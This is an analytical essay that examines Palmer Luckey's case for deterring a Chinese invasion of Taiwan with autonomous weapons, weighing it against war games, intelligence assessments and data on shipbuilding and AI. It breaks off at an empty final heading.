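# Palmer Luckey on military competition with China and the defense of Taiwan

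## Luckey's argument about China and Taiwan

Palmer Luckey is an American inventor and co-founder of Anduril Industries, which makes drones, missiles, uncrewed submarines and the software that links them. He argues that China is the main threat to the United States and its allies, and that only large numbers of autonomous weapons can deter it from attacking Taiwan. An autonomous weapon can find, select and attack targets without a person steering it at that moment. Luckey started the virtual-reality company Oculus at 19 and sold it to Facebook in 2014 for $2 billion. Facebook fired him in 2017, by his account because he had given $9,000 to the wrong political candidate, and he co-founded Anduril the same year. Under the cost-plus contracts common in US defense, the government repays a company's costs and adds a fee, so a slow and expensive project can earn more than a quick one. Anduril instead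 develops products with its own money and then sells them. In an interview recorded on May 7, Luckey told the Hoover Institution (2026) that the company had put $900 million into the FQ-44 Fury autonomous fighter and the factory for it. *Oculus founder Palmer Luckey is back, revolutionizing warfare* (Mathews, 2024) reported that investors valued Anduril at $14 billion in late 2024. By the time of the Hoover interview, they valued it at around $60 billion.

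China claims Taiwan, a democratically governed island whose government rejects the claim. US law requires Washington to provide Taiwan with the means to defend itself but does not commit the US to fight for it. China objects to every sale and has sanctioned many US arms companies and Luckey personally, as Blanchard (2026) reported in *Defence firm Anduril says US delay on Taiwan arms sales affecting its business*. The island matters far beyond the region because of its chip factories. Luckey says they make over 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and he predicts that losing them would cost the world tens of trillions of dollars and cause the worst depression in a century.

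### The case in five premises

Luckey makes his case in pieces, across speeches and interviews. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. China is the largest threat, and its leader, Xi Jinping, means what he says. Luckey told students this at National Taiwan University on August 4, 2025, in a speech that Luckey published as *I Saw the Future of War* (2025). The lesson he drew from Ukraine was to believe dictators when they speak. He quoted Xi as saying that "reunification" with Taiwan is "inevitable" and that China's military should be "built to fight."
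2. China is building one force for one purpose, while the United States prepares for every kind of war. In the May 2026 Hoover interview Luckey said that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has to invade and occupy Taiwan, and could then use whatever is left against Japanese, Philippine and Korean islands. The US military wants to be able to fight on two or more fronts anywhere in the world, in any climate, against any weapon.
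3. The United States cannot match China in ships, missiles or people. Luckey said so in his TED talk of April 8, 2025, published as *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III* (2025). China, he said, has the world's largest navy, coast guard, standing ground force and missile arsenal, and Americans should not try to catch up by traditional means.
4. AI is the "only possible way" to offset those numbers. In the same talk Luckey gave two reasons for not simply using remote control. A war of this size would need more machines than there are people to pilot them, and an enemy who jams the radio link disables every remotely piloted weapon at once.
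5. An enemy that expects to lose will not attack. Countries go to war, Luckey told the TED audience, only when they disagree about who will win, and Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine because he believed that he could.

The last premise is a version of deterrence by denial, which means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail, rather than by threatening punishment afterwards.

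Anduril was using the first premise to sell weapons two years before the Taipei speech. Semafor's *The startup with a plan to defend Taiwan* (2023) summed up the company's pitch as the claim that Xi means it when he allegedly says his military should be ready to retake Taiwan by 2027. The quotations Luckey uses establish what Xi wants, but Luckey is inferring that Xi would fight for it within a few years, even with heavy losses.

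Luckey overstates the second premise. China is also building aircraft carriers and more nuclear weapons, and Anduril's own strategy chief, Christian Brose, pointed to the nuclear buildup when he spoke to Semafor. The US Office of Naval Intelligence has written that "the China problem is not all about Taiwan." A weaker version of the premise is reasonable, because Taiwan lies about 100 miles off the Chinese coast, while American forces would have to fight there from across an ocean and still meet their commitments elsewhere.

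The argument depends most on the fifth premise, since without it the weapons might win a war but would not prevent one. Luckey's favorite example, Ukraine, counts against this premise. He told the students in Taipei that US planners had expected Ukraine to last three days. Ukraine was far stronger than that, but its strength did not deter Russia because Moscow had not seen it. Weapons deter only if the attacker knows about them and believes they work. Even then, a government may attack against bad odds because it expects worse ones later. Japan's leaders knew in 1941 that the United States would outproduce them in a long war, and they struck Pearl Harbor anyway. At the end of the TED talk, Luckey invokes Pearl Harbor as what his weapons would prevent. Yet he has also described Xi as running out of time to act because of an aging population and a weakening economy, and such a leader might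 prefer a poor chance now to no chance later.

### Four imagined wars

Luckey opened the TED talk by describing a hypothetical surprise Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In his scenario, ballistic missiles knock out Taiwan's air bases and command centers before it can fire a shot. Cyberattacks cripple the island's infrastructure while the Chinese navy moves in with amphibious ships and carriers. The United States tries to respond but has too few weapons and too few ships and aircraft to carry them. Swarms of anti-ship missiles sink its warships, and its outnumbered pilots are shot down one by one. Its precision munitions run out in eight days, a figure for which Luckey cited no study. Taiwan falls within weeks.

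He then imagined the same attack against a defense that includes autonomous weapons. Autonomous drones, which allies have already stationed in the region, launch within seconds and intercept incoming Chinese bombers and cruise missiles. Uncrewed submarines, drone warships and autonomous aircraft strike from unpredictable places alongside crewed forces. AI-piloted fighters win dogfights by reacting faster than a human could, and robotic sentries and long-range missiles stop the landing before any Chinese soldiers get ashore.

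The Taipei speech ended with two more scenarios, in which Taiwan defends itself. In the first, Xi orders an invasion in 2029. Thousands of AI-powered drones attack the fleet, along with autonomous submarines and surface craft, and cheap missiles stop hundreds of fighter jets. The force that China spent decades building is gone for a generation. In the second, which Luckey prefers, no one fires. Xi asks his generals to work out how an invasion would go, they conclude for the first time that Taiwan would win decisively, and he gives up the idea. This is deterrence by denial, and it at least addresses the problem with Ukraine, because the generals know what Taiwan has.

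Luckey gave his two audiences different accounts of who would be in the war. He told Americans about "our" fighter swarms and about standing with allies. He told students in Taipei that allies would give support and that there was "nobody else" to build the arsenal. The timing also differs from Anduril's internal "China 27" rule, under which the company should invest on the assumption that China will move on Taiwan sometime in 2027. All four stories are about an invasion rather than a blockade, in which China would cut off the island's shipping and air traffic without landing troops. Drones massed against a landing fleet would have fewer targets in a blockade.

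### The shipbuilding figures

Luckey's best-known figure for the third premise, from the TED talk, is that China has 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. On Joe Rogan's podcast in October 2025, he put the figure at 300 and applied it to naval shipbuilding specifically. He said China could build 300 aircraft carriers in the time America takes to build one, in a passage quoted in Defence Connect's *Insight*.

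The lower figure comes from an Office of Naval Intelligence slide reproduced in *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China's 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity* (Trevithick, 2023). The Navy confirmed to Trevithick that the slide was genuine. It puts the capacity of Chinese shipyards at about 23.25 million gross tons and that of American yards at under 100,000, a ratio of about 232 to 1. Gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume, so tankers, bulk carriers and container ships dominate any such total. China builds those in enormous quantities, often in the same yards as its warships. Trevithick adds that it is unclear how much American commercial capacity the analysts counted. A Navy spokesperson told him that the slide drew on public sources and was meant to provide "context and trends."

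So the ratio describes a mostly commercial industry, not how many warships each country can launch. The same slide has a better comparison for warships. It lists 355 Chinese naval ships and 296 American ones in 2020, and projects 475 Chinese ships and 305 to 317 American ones in 2035, about one and a half times as many. The slide also doesn't support the claim about carriers, because the Navy counted more than 50 Chinese dry docks large enough to hold one, far fewer than 300. There is a ratio above 300 in market share. The U.S. Naval Institute's *United States Must Improve Its Shipbuilding Capacity* gives China 46.59 percent of world shipbuilding and the United States 0.13 percent, or about 358 to one, but that too is mainly a count of merchant ships.

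Even so, China builds far more ships than the United States. *China Dominates the Shipbuilding Industry*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that China's largest state-owned builder produced more commercial tonnage in 2024 than the whole US industry has since the end of World War II. Luckey is also right that China requires many merchant ships to meet military standards, with decks strong enough for tanks, so that they can join an invasion. But shipyards matter most in a long war, when each side has to repair and replace what it loses, as CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup* notes. In the scenario from Luckey's TED talk, Taiwan falls within weeks, so the outcome would depend on the ships already afloat.

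### What he admires about China

Luckey wants to deter China, but he speaks highly of its manufacturing and engineering. He once made millions of virtual-reality headsets there, and he told the Hoover audience that a dollar spent in China goes about ten times as far. He said a development program that costs a million dollars in America costs $50,000 to $100,000 in China. He says cheap labor no longer explains this, because Chinese factories have automated most of the labor-intensive work. He also says China has the world's best battery engineers and many of its best metallurgists and optical engineers. He complained that American universities now train people to pick components and draw up a nominal layout, then send it to "the real engineers in China" to turn into something a factory can make.

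Luckey thinks the United States is still far ahead on original invention, which Silicon Valley calls going from "zero to one." He attributes this to Chinese schools, which he says sort children early and make it hard to change fields later, so few people learn to connect one field with another. He allows for exceptions, such as a founder of the drone maker DJI. To protect the American advantage, he wants the government to keep many more patents secret, because China can download every published one each morning.

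The tenfold figure is based on Luckey's own experience of consumer electronics. It may carry over to small drones, which use many of the same batteries, motors and cameras, but there is less reason to think it applies to submarines or ballistic missiles. Some Chinese readers found Luckey's praise especially credible. An article on the business site Huxiu, *被中国制裁的美国军火商Palmer Luckey称中国效率优势十倍，工程师全球顶尖* (2026), argued that praise from a competitor is intelligence, while praise from your own side is propaganda. This gives Luckey too much credit, because he sells weapons for use against China and so has every reason to describe it as formidable.

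### How large is the US lead in AI?

In March 2026 Luckey told the news site Axios that the American lead over China in AI was "extremely small." His fuller answer, in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Palmer Luckey Warns US Lead Over China In AI Is 'Extremely Small'*, combines the claim that Chinese developers have caught up by copying, particularly by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), with the claim that Beijing puts AI to use in its military and police much faster than Washington does.

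There is plenty of evidence on the first claim, but the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Measured in time, it is several months. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag was up to nine months and that export controls and a crackdown on distillation were both holding back Chinese labs.

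The gap looks much narrower in test scores. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 10 to 15 percent over the year before June 2026 and at 6 percent in June. By October, the figure in the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) was around 3 percent. The two kinds of measure can both be right, because strong models score close together near the top of a test and a few points can represent months of work. The gap also varies by task. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models on a public ranking for one kind of coding, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on tests by the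 British and American governments, found the same model significantly below the newest frontier models on cyberattack tasks.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation may explain some of that unevenness. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, posted on LessWrong on December 1, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. They single out distillation because its effect is plausibly large and it is comparatively fixable. If they are right, the United States could widen the narrow lead that worries Luckey.

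Calling the gap "extremely small" is still defensible for Luckey's purposes, because militaries take years to field a weapon and a country that adopts AI quickly can easily make up eight months. But these tests mostly measure language models, and Luckey told the Hoover audience that the AI in a fighter jet is "radically different," so the results don't show whose drones are better at recognizing a destroyer.

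A narrow lead is a problem for his fourth premise. If AI offsets China's numbers, and China has nearly the same AI, cheaper factories and a government that moves faster, then China can have swarms too, and bigger ones. In *Defense revolution is underway*, an article for the *Taipei Times*, Luckey (2026) wrote that China had made significant progress in autonomous weapons over the past year. He answered that democracies can outbuild and out-innovate dictators, which is hard to reconcile with what he had said about Chinese factories a month earlier.

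Brose gave Semafor a better answer when he said a defender needs fewer weapons than the attacker. An invasion fleet has to cross open water toward anti-ship missiles, air defenses and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle in search of a target and are destroyed when they strike it. Brose said enough of those weapons "would give China pause." His argument depends on geography and large numbers of cheap weapons, and it could hold even if the United States lost its lead in AI entirely.

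Luckey's argument depends on the weapons arriving in time. He told the TED audience that the technology "is available today." Thirteen months later, when asked how soon the US Navy could remake itself around automation, he said about five years for useful contributions and ten for "the really interesting things."

### His own warning

At the Hoover event, Luckey said people should take what he says with "a pound of salt" because he is "the guy making billions of dollars" and has a pitch deck that promises investors tens of billions. Asked whether a $1.5 trillion Pentagon budget was too large, he replied that he could not say so because he would then be likely to get less of it.

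Luckey has a direct business interest in Taiwan. Its army uses Anduril's Altius drones, and in 2025 the island unveiled the Barracuda-500, a low-cost autonomous cruise missile, as a joint product with the company. In September 2026 Luckey told reporters in Taipei that President Trump's delay in approving a $14 billion arms package was "definitely affecting the business," and that he had discussed Taiwan arms sales with Trump, Blanchard reported. On the same visit he urged Taiwan to make more weapons for export, arguing that foreign orders would sustain the industry it needs for long-term deterrence, according to Focus Taiwan's *Anduril founder urges Taiwan to expand defense production, exports* (2026). Anduril, which buys parts from Taiwanese suppliers, would also gain from such an expansion.

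Not all of Luckey's advice is self-serving. He wants the Pentagon to restock the Tomahawk cruise missile, which Anduril does not make, and he accepts that aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons do not suit his way of doing business. He recommends getting a second opinion from the people who use the weapons, such as the Air Force unit now flying the Fury. Those users know the aircraft better than any outside critic, but they are also his customers.

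Others disagree with Luckey about how likely a Chinese attack is, how soon it might come, and whether autonomous weapons can perform as well in the Taiwan Strait as they do in his scenarios. They also disagree with him about whether arming allies will deter China if the United States acts as what he calls the "world gun store" and doesn't promise to fight beside them.

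## Will China attack Taiwan, and would it win today?

Anduril's China 27 rule lets the company fund weapons that troops could have by 2027, but not ones that would enter service in the 2030s. Luckey explained why on Joe Rogan's podcast in October 2025, according to Briefly's *Palmer Luckey says Anduril has an internal 'China 27' strategy*. He said he would feel stupid if he had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a weapon that wasn't ready when "a gigantic fight" began. He also said he might have the date wrong, and that an attack "might be never."

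The rule is a planning assumption, but Luckey also makes a forecast. He told Rogan it was "very likely" that China would move on Taiwan, and Defence Connect's *Luckey forecasts next war will be won on transformed civilian manufacturing* quotes his reasons for thinking Xi has only a short time to do it. Luckey says Xi has a political window in which he could show that he reunified China, and that the aging population becomes a bigger problem the longer he waits. He also says Beijing is propping up the economy with fake growth, fake demand and fake construction, which helps pay for the military buildup but can't go on indefinitely.

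His other evidence is that China requires civilian ships, including car ferries, to have decks that can carry tanks. He told the podcaster Shawn Ryan, in an interview covered in Defence Connect's *Palmer Luckey discusses rebuilding US defence industry, weaponising visas and expansionist China*, that a country so practiced at cutting corners would not pay for such decks unless it expected to use them.

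The ferries are good evidence that China wants to be able to invade, but little evidence of when it might, because ships last for decades. The other reasons might put a leader in a hurry, but none is specific to 2027. China's population, for example, will be even older in 2035. Luckey also leaves out a strong reason for Xi to wait. The PLA keeps getting stronger, and if the military balance is moving in China's favor, delay helps Beijing. Adm. Sam Paparo, the top US commander in the Pacific, said on December 5, 2026 that China had added more than 30 warships, 200 fighters and 800 ballistic missiles in 18 months (Altman 2026, *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*).

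### Where the 2027 date comes from

The 2027 date started as an American warning. In March 2021 Adm. Philip Davidson, then head of US Indo-Pacific Command, told Congress that China's buildup could threaten Taiwan within six years, a period that soon became known as the "Davidson window." Anduril adopted its rule at about the same time. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said US intelligence knew that Xi had told the PLA to be ready by 2027, its centenary, to invade Taiwan successfully. China has never publicly confirmed the order.

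Neither man said that China would attack in 2027, though many people took Burns to mean that. Gen. Ronald Clark, who helped prepare Davidson's testimony and now commands the US Army in the Pacific, still treats the date as a deadline for his own forces to be ready, according to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026). China 27 assumes that the PLA will invade in 2027, when that is only the year by which it is supposed to be *able* to.

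In *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon told Congress that Beijing expects its forces to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. It said the PLA was making steady progress and refining options to take the island by "brute force." Andrew Erickson writes in War on the Rocks that to meet this goal, the PLA must be able to beat Taiwan and the United States together with losses Beijing would accept, deter or limit American intervention, and keep US allies from joining in or opening other fronts. That is much harder than landing troops on the island. According to Pentagon findings described in Focus Taiwan's *China may see full attack as best unification option* (2025), China's leaders see the PLA improving but aren't sure it could seize Taiwan while holding off US forces.

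### The case against an early attack

US intelligence agencies jointly judged in March 2026, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's Annual Threat Assessment (ODNI, 2026), that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan" to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. The only date they mention for unification is 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, by which Beijing says "national rejuvenation" requires it. They expected China to spend 2026 trying to create the conditions for unification without a war. They wrote that Chinese officials recognize an invasion would be "extremely challenging" and carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened.

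Luckey hopes Xi's generals will conclude that they would lose, deterring Xi from attacking. If the agencies are right, Chinese officials already have serious doubts, even though no one has built the autonomous arsenal Luckey recommends, partly because the United States might intervene.

China's foreign ministry objected to the assessment the day after its release. The assessment and the Pentagon report can both be right, since the assessment is mainly about China's intentions and the report is mainly about the capabilities it is building. But the agencies qualified their judgment with "currently," and intentions can change much faster than fleets. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, published another criticism, that the unclassified assessment analyzes only an invasion, although China has other ways to use force.

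By October, US officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Xi's anti-corruption purges had slowed military preparations and left the Central Military Commission, which once had seven members, with only two active ones, including Xi. Beijing also wanted to see who would win Taiwan's 2028 election. The officials were more worried about what might follow if the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which champions Taiwan's separate identity, won a fourth straight term, and one of them said, "I think 2028 becomes pretty sporty."

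Local elections in late November made that outcome look a little more likely. Ha (2026) reported in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* that the DPP made great gains but failed to unseat incumbents from the main opposition party, the Kuomintang, in key cities. Local results are a poor guide to national ones in Taiwan. The DPP did badly in the 2022 local elections and still won the presidency 14 months later.

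Paparo's account in December was more worrying. He said that China's confidence was increasing and that this year's training operation was its largest ever, breaking the record set last year. But one of the officials who spoke to Reuters had said that China's exercises were smaller and less threatening in 2025 than in recent years, that they had recovered only a bit in 2026, and that Chinese officers seemed dissatisfied with their readiness. The two may have been counting different things. Paparo also had reason to emphasize the threat, because he was arguing for more investment in his forces, and the official had reason to play it down, because the president was seeking better relations with Xi. Even Paparo avoids treating 2027 as a deadline.

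Xi's public language is a weak sign of a calmer approach. When a Chinese policy statement in February 2025 left out a familiar line about the "peaceful development" of relations across the strait, the Pentagon treated the omission as a sign of growing pressure. Xi returned to the theme of peaceful development in a speech around the end of September 2026.

### Planning for a war that may not come

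Luckey has moved his own date. In June 2026 he told a reporter in Taipei that anything relevant to 2027 had "already been decided" and that Anduril was now working on things that would be useful only in 2028 or 2029 (Lin, 2026, *Anduril founder says Taiwan should become arms exporter; warns against China*). Much of this shift simply reflects the passage of time, because a weapon begun in mid-2026 would rarely be ready by 2027. The new dates also fit the officials' view that the danger rises after Taiwan's election. But if Luckey's planning date moves forward every year, a year without an attack can never count against it. The date therefore isn't evidence about China's plans, though planning this way may be sensible for a company.

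Planning for an early war can make sense even if one is unlikely, because the two possible mistakes have such different costs. A weapon that arrives too early costs money to store and maintain. One that arrives after the war has started may be no use at all. Put roughly, rushing is worthwhile when

*p* × *D* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of an attack before the slower weapon would be ready, *D* is the damage that having weapons sooner would prevent, and *C* is the extra cost of hurrying. Suppose that losing Taiwan's chip factories would cost the world $10 trillion, which is less than Luckey's estimate, that the chance of an early attack is only 2 percent, and that the early weapons would reduce the expected loss from such an attack by a twentieth. Then *D* is $500 billion, and hurrying is worth up to $10 billion. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why "an attack in 2027 is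 unlikely" doesn't refute China 27.

The calculation leaves out some important drawbacks. Money spent on weapons for 2027 is not available for better ones in the 2030s, so if China attacks in 2033, Luckey could feel stupid for the opposite reason. Small drones go out of date quickly, and an enemy may learn to jam stockpiled drones before anyone uses them. A rushed buildup could also make Xi more likely to attack in 2028 if he expects Taiwan to be much harder to invade in 2029. Luckey's own plan for a highly automated US Navy would fail the China 27 test, because he puts its most interesting parts about ten years away.

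Anduril's interests also differ from the public's, because the company gets paid for the weapons it sells even if they neither prevent a war nor help win one.

### Blockade or invasion?

Although Luckey's best-known scenarios all involve a landing, he told Rogan that China probably wouldn't want to launch a full-scale invasion. He expects a blockade instead. He says making Taiwan a "very prickly porcupine" with sea mines and missiles would deter both.

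The Pentagon is less sure that China would stop at a blockade. Its report lists four options: coercion short of war, missile and air strikes, a blockade lasting weeks or months, and an invasion. The Pentagon considers an invasion the riskiest but most decisive of these, and says Beijing could decide it is "the only prudent option." The report doesn't assess what would make a blockade succeed or fail. One of the officials who spoke to Reuters said China had learned from the wars in Ukraine and Iran to move fast and avoid a long conflict. That lesson counts against a blockade, which works slowly and gives other countries time to respond. But China can call off a blockade more easily than a failed landing. The public evidence doesn't settle whether Luckey is right.

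In *Lights Out?* (2025), a CSIS report, Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, varying how much force China used and how far the United States got involved. Energy was Taiwan's weakest point, because the island imports nearly all its fuel and stores only enough natural gas for a week or two. American help could keep supplies coming, but many ships and lives were lost when the fighting escalated. The researchers concluded that a blockade would be damaging and risky for China too, because both sides would face pressure to escalate, which could lead to an invasion or a major naval war.

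### Would Taiwan fall within weeks?

In Luckey's TED scenario, the United States tries to help but runs out of precision munitions in eight days, and Taiwan falls within weeks. The Free Press' *Palmer Luckey and Bari Weiss on the Future of American Power* opens with a similar claim, that US forces lose almost every Pentagon war game against China. Those games are mostly classified, so outsiders can't check their assumptions. Militaries also use war games to look for weaknesses, often by making the scenarios especially hard, so the share of games lost doesn't measure the probability of losing a real war.

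The most detailed public test suggests the opposite. For *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), the same three researchers simulated a 2026 Chinese invasion 24 times. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing and Taiwan kept its independence from Beijing. China usually got troops ashore, but it could not supply and reinforce them once missiles and submarines had sunk much of its amphibious fleet.

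Every side suffered heavy losses in the games. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers, 10 to 20 other large warships and about 3,200 troops in three weeks. China lost roughly 138 major ships, 155 combat aircraft and 10,000 troops. Luckey is right that such a war would devastate American forces, but he seems to be wrong about how. In his story, Chinese forces shoot down American pilots one by one. In the games, missiles destroyed most of the lost American aircraft on the ground. That suggests spending more on concrete shelters and on spreading aircraft among more airfields, neither of which requires AI.

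The favorable results depended on four conditions. Taiwan's army had to keep fighting, and its weapons had to be on the island already, since nobody could ship in more once the war began. American forces needed to use their bases in Japan and have plenty of missiles that could hit Chinese ships from a safe distance. In the scenario without American intervention, China won.

The games also rely on 2022 estimates of the forces China would have in 2026, and the growth Paparo described may have exceeded those estimates, especially in ballistic missiles. The games left out nuclear weapons. *Confronting Armageddon* (2024), a later set of 15 games by the same team, included them and found that the pressure to use them was greatest when China's invasion was close to failing. If deterrence failed, a defense strong enough to defeat the PLA could therefore raise the risk of nuclear use, and the scenarios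 in which Luckey's weapons stop an invasion don't cover what Xi would do next.

### How long would the missiles last?

Luckey's eight-day figure is close to a published estimate for one weapon. In *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* (2023), Seth Jones of CSIS drew on the invasion games and estimated that the United States would run out of its Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles in less than a week. The arsenal as a whole lasted longer than eight days, with American forces typically firing more than 5,000 long-range missiles over three weeks. The shortage was serious, but the United States usually won the games anyway.

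Those figures predate the 2026 war with Iran. Luckey told the Hoover Institution in May that the country needed to refill magazines it had "just depleted, firing everything out of them." Paparo, however, said that anti-ship weapons matter most in a war over Taiwan and that the United States had, "for the very most part," kept its supply of them. Altman found signs that American forces had used some anti-ship missiles against Iran, though apparently not many.

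The larger worries are about Tomahawk cruise missiles and the interceptors fired by the Patriot and THAAD missile-defense systems. Paparo said his command needs more of both kinds of interceptor, along with air-to-air weapons and the JASSM-ER, a long-range cruise missile launched from aircraft. The interceptors help protect air bases, where the United States lost most of its aircraft in the CSIS games. An invasion fleet would probably still face most of the anti-ship missiles that existed before the Iran war, but American losses could be even heavier than in the games.

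## Can autonomous weapons stop an attack?

The anti-ship missiles that sank the invasion fleet in the CSIS games are hard to replace. One Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile costs about $3 million and takes two years to build, according to *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a February 2025 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. In an April 2026 interview with the Hoover Institution, Brose complained that Pentagon spending on another missile, the JASSM, had doubled in ten years while production rose by only 14 percent. Anduril wants to add large numbers of cheaper autonomous weapons to the small stock of expensive ones.

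### How the weapons would defeat a crossing

Luckey gives few details of how his scenarios would work. Sensors would find the ships, and Anduril's Lattice software would combine the sensor data into one picture and share the targets with the drones, missiles and uncrewed submarines. The fullest public plan of this kind is in *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The plan divides the last 80 km of the crossing into four zones.

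1. **80 to 40 km from Taiwan.** High-altitude drones or balloons and small underwater drones report where the fleet is heading. Large uncrewed submarines attack first. Drone boats carrying at least 180 kg of explosives then ram the ships, while attack drones, decoys and a few cruise missiles arrive by air.
2. **40 to 5 km.** The big amphibious ships stop here to launch landing craft, which have only guns and shoulder-fired missiles against aircraft. Minefields laid by drones slow the craft and push them into predictable lanes, where 15 to 20 attack drones at a time hit them.
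3. **The last 5 km.** Landing craft approach in waves of about 20 and need around ten minutes to reach the shore. Defenders can now see them and use small drones, rockets and short-range missiles.
4. **The beach.** The craft have to stop to unload. Mines block the exits while small drones attack the troops.

The defenders don't have to sink every ship, because a hit that wrecks a ship's radar or communications can put it out of action for days, and China needs each ship to cross many times. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that the Chinese navy's amphibious ships can land about 19,000 troops in one trip. By comparison, the Allies landed 156,000 on the first day in Normandy.

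Unlike Luckey in his TED scenario, Pettyjohn and Campbell don't expect drones to blunt the first attack. They think trying to stop the opening bombardment would be expensive and probably futile, so they want Taiwanese units to hide, survive it and save their weapons for the fleet. Their plan also relies much less on shared targeting data than his, because they expect Chinese jamming to cut it off. The long-range weapons in their plan need only the fleet's approximate location and then attack any ship they meet, which wastes some of them on decoys and militia boats.

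Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a raid by 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would damage about ten ships. The drones alone would hit two or three. At that rate, it would take roughly 330 to 500 drones to damage ten ships, and China has more than 140 major surface warships. Later raids might do better as the ships run out of interceptors. The estimate comes from calculation rather than testing, but it suggests that cheap drones are most useful for drawing fire away from better missiles. Brose agrees and recommends "blended salvos" of cheap and expensive weapons.

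### Why Luckey rejects remote control

The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only what an operator has selected. Luckey wants full autonomy because an enemy can jam remote control and there would be too few pilots. The second problem is especially serious in Taiwan, whose military is chronically short of people.

The war in Ukraine supports Luckey's point about jamming. Some Ukrainian units went back to steering drones through a wire, and Ukrainian companies developed "pixel lock," which lets an operator choose a target and keeps the drone flying toward it if the link fails. These solutions work when the operator can already see the target, but they are much less help to a drone searching for a ship 80 km away, so the case for autonomy is strongest for long-range weapons. But drones that attack as a coordinated swarm have to exchange data, so jamming can stop them from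 coordinating even if each drone keeps flying.

Luckey also points out that autonomous weapons are old. He told the TED audience that sea mines, radar-seeking missiles and the Aegis defenses on American destroyers can all attack without a person choosing each target. He is right, but those weapons respond to a narrow range of signals, and finding the right ship in a crowded strait is harder. He told the Hoover Institution that he would bet his life on software never mistaking a fishing boat for a destroyer, because a destroyer's heat, outline, radio emissions and wake are distinctive. Civilian ferries would be harder to identify as targets, because one carrying tanks looks much like one carrying cars. By 2019 the PLA had access to at least 63 ferries suitable for military transport.

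### How soon would they work?

The Belfer Center paper calls autonomous weapons necessary for defending Taiwan, which makes its doubts about them more telling. It estimated that fully autonomous weapons for that purpose were at least five years away, so 2030 at the earliest, and compared the optimism about them to that about self-driving cars. Intelligence from Chinese exercises is too limited to train weapons for a large war, so developers need simulated data, which may not match a real battle. Jamming would also cut a weapon off from remote computers, so it has to run its AI on board, which uses a lot of power. AI has improved very quickly since the paper came out, and the software may be ready sooner than it predicted, but developers still have no recordings of a Chinese invasion fleet under fire.

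Luckey's five- and ten-year estimates for automating the US Navy point to 2031 and 2036. By 2036 he wants a fleet of at least 1,000 ships, most with very small crews. An aircraft carrier would need 120 people instead of 5,000. He would seal some ships in argon-filled wrappers until a war, an idea he calls the "Twinkie ship." Ships take longer to build than drones, so his dates aren't directly comparable with the Belfer Center's.

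Defenses against drones are improving too. The Belfer Center paper reports that drones in Ukraine had become less effective since late summer 2024 because of jamming, false GPS signals and other countermeasures. It predicts that China's guns, jammers, lasers and microwave weapons will have a similar effect. Better jamming strengthens Luckey's case for autonomy, as the paper notes, but guns and microwave weapons don't, because they can destroy an autonomous drone as easily as a piloted one.

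China can build drone swarms too, though in Luckey's TED scenario only the defenders have drones. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) concluded that Chinese forces were better placed to use drones in an invasion than either the United States or Taiwan. A 2025 CNAS report warned that massed Chinese drones could overwhelm American forces, causing them to lose the war.

### Mines and missiles against a blockade

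Luckey's proposals for countering a blockade are more conventional. According to Briefly, he told Rogan that Taiwan should have missiles, missile defenses, and sea mines that make a blockade "basically impossible" to carry out without losing the fleet. Mines threaten ships patrolling close to ports, and missiles can reach those farther out. Taiwan would need to let its own fuel tankers through, so it would want mines that can tell ships apart. One American design, the Hammerhead, analyzes the signatures of passing ships and launches a homing torpedo at one it identifies as hostile.

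Taiwanese mines would work better against warships than against the blockade the Belfer Center paper describes. In that scenario, China announces new customs inspections, and its coast guard crews board merchant ships near Taiwan's main ports. China can also hold ships in mainland harbors, far from any Taiwanese mine. If a mine sank a coast guard vessel during an inspection, Taiwan might have caused the first deaths of the conflict.

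The paper predicts that American leaders would keep fully autonomous weapons out of such a crisis because they wouldn't trust software to decide whether China had crossed a red line. They might allow surveillance drones and smart mines, so the paper's view partly matches Luckey's. Autonomous weapons also make a poor tripwire because Washington can't easily prove that it has programmed them to fire, and Beijing could test the limits a little at a time. Luckey's mines and missiles might still inflict losses on a blockading force, but they don't depend on the AI that he calls the only way to offset China's numbers.

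### What carries over from Ukraine

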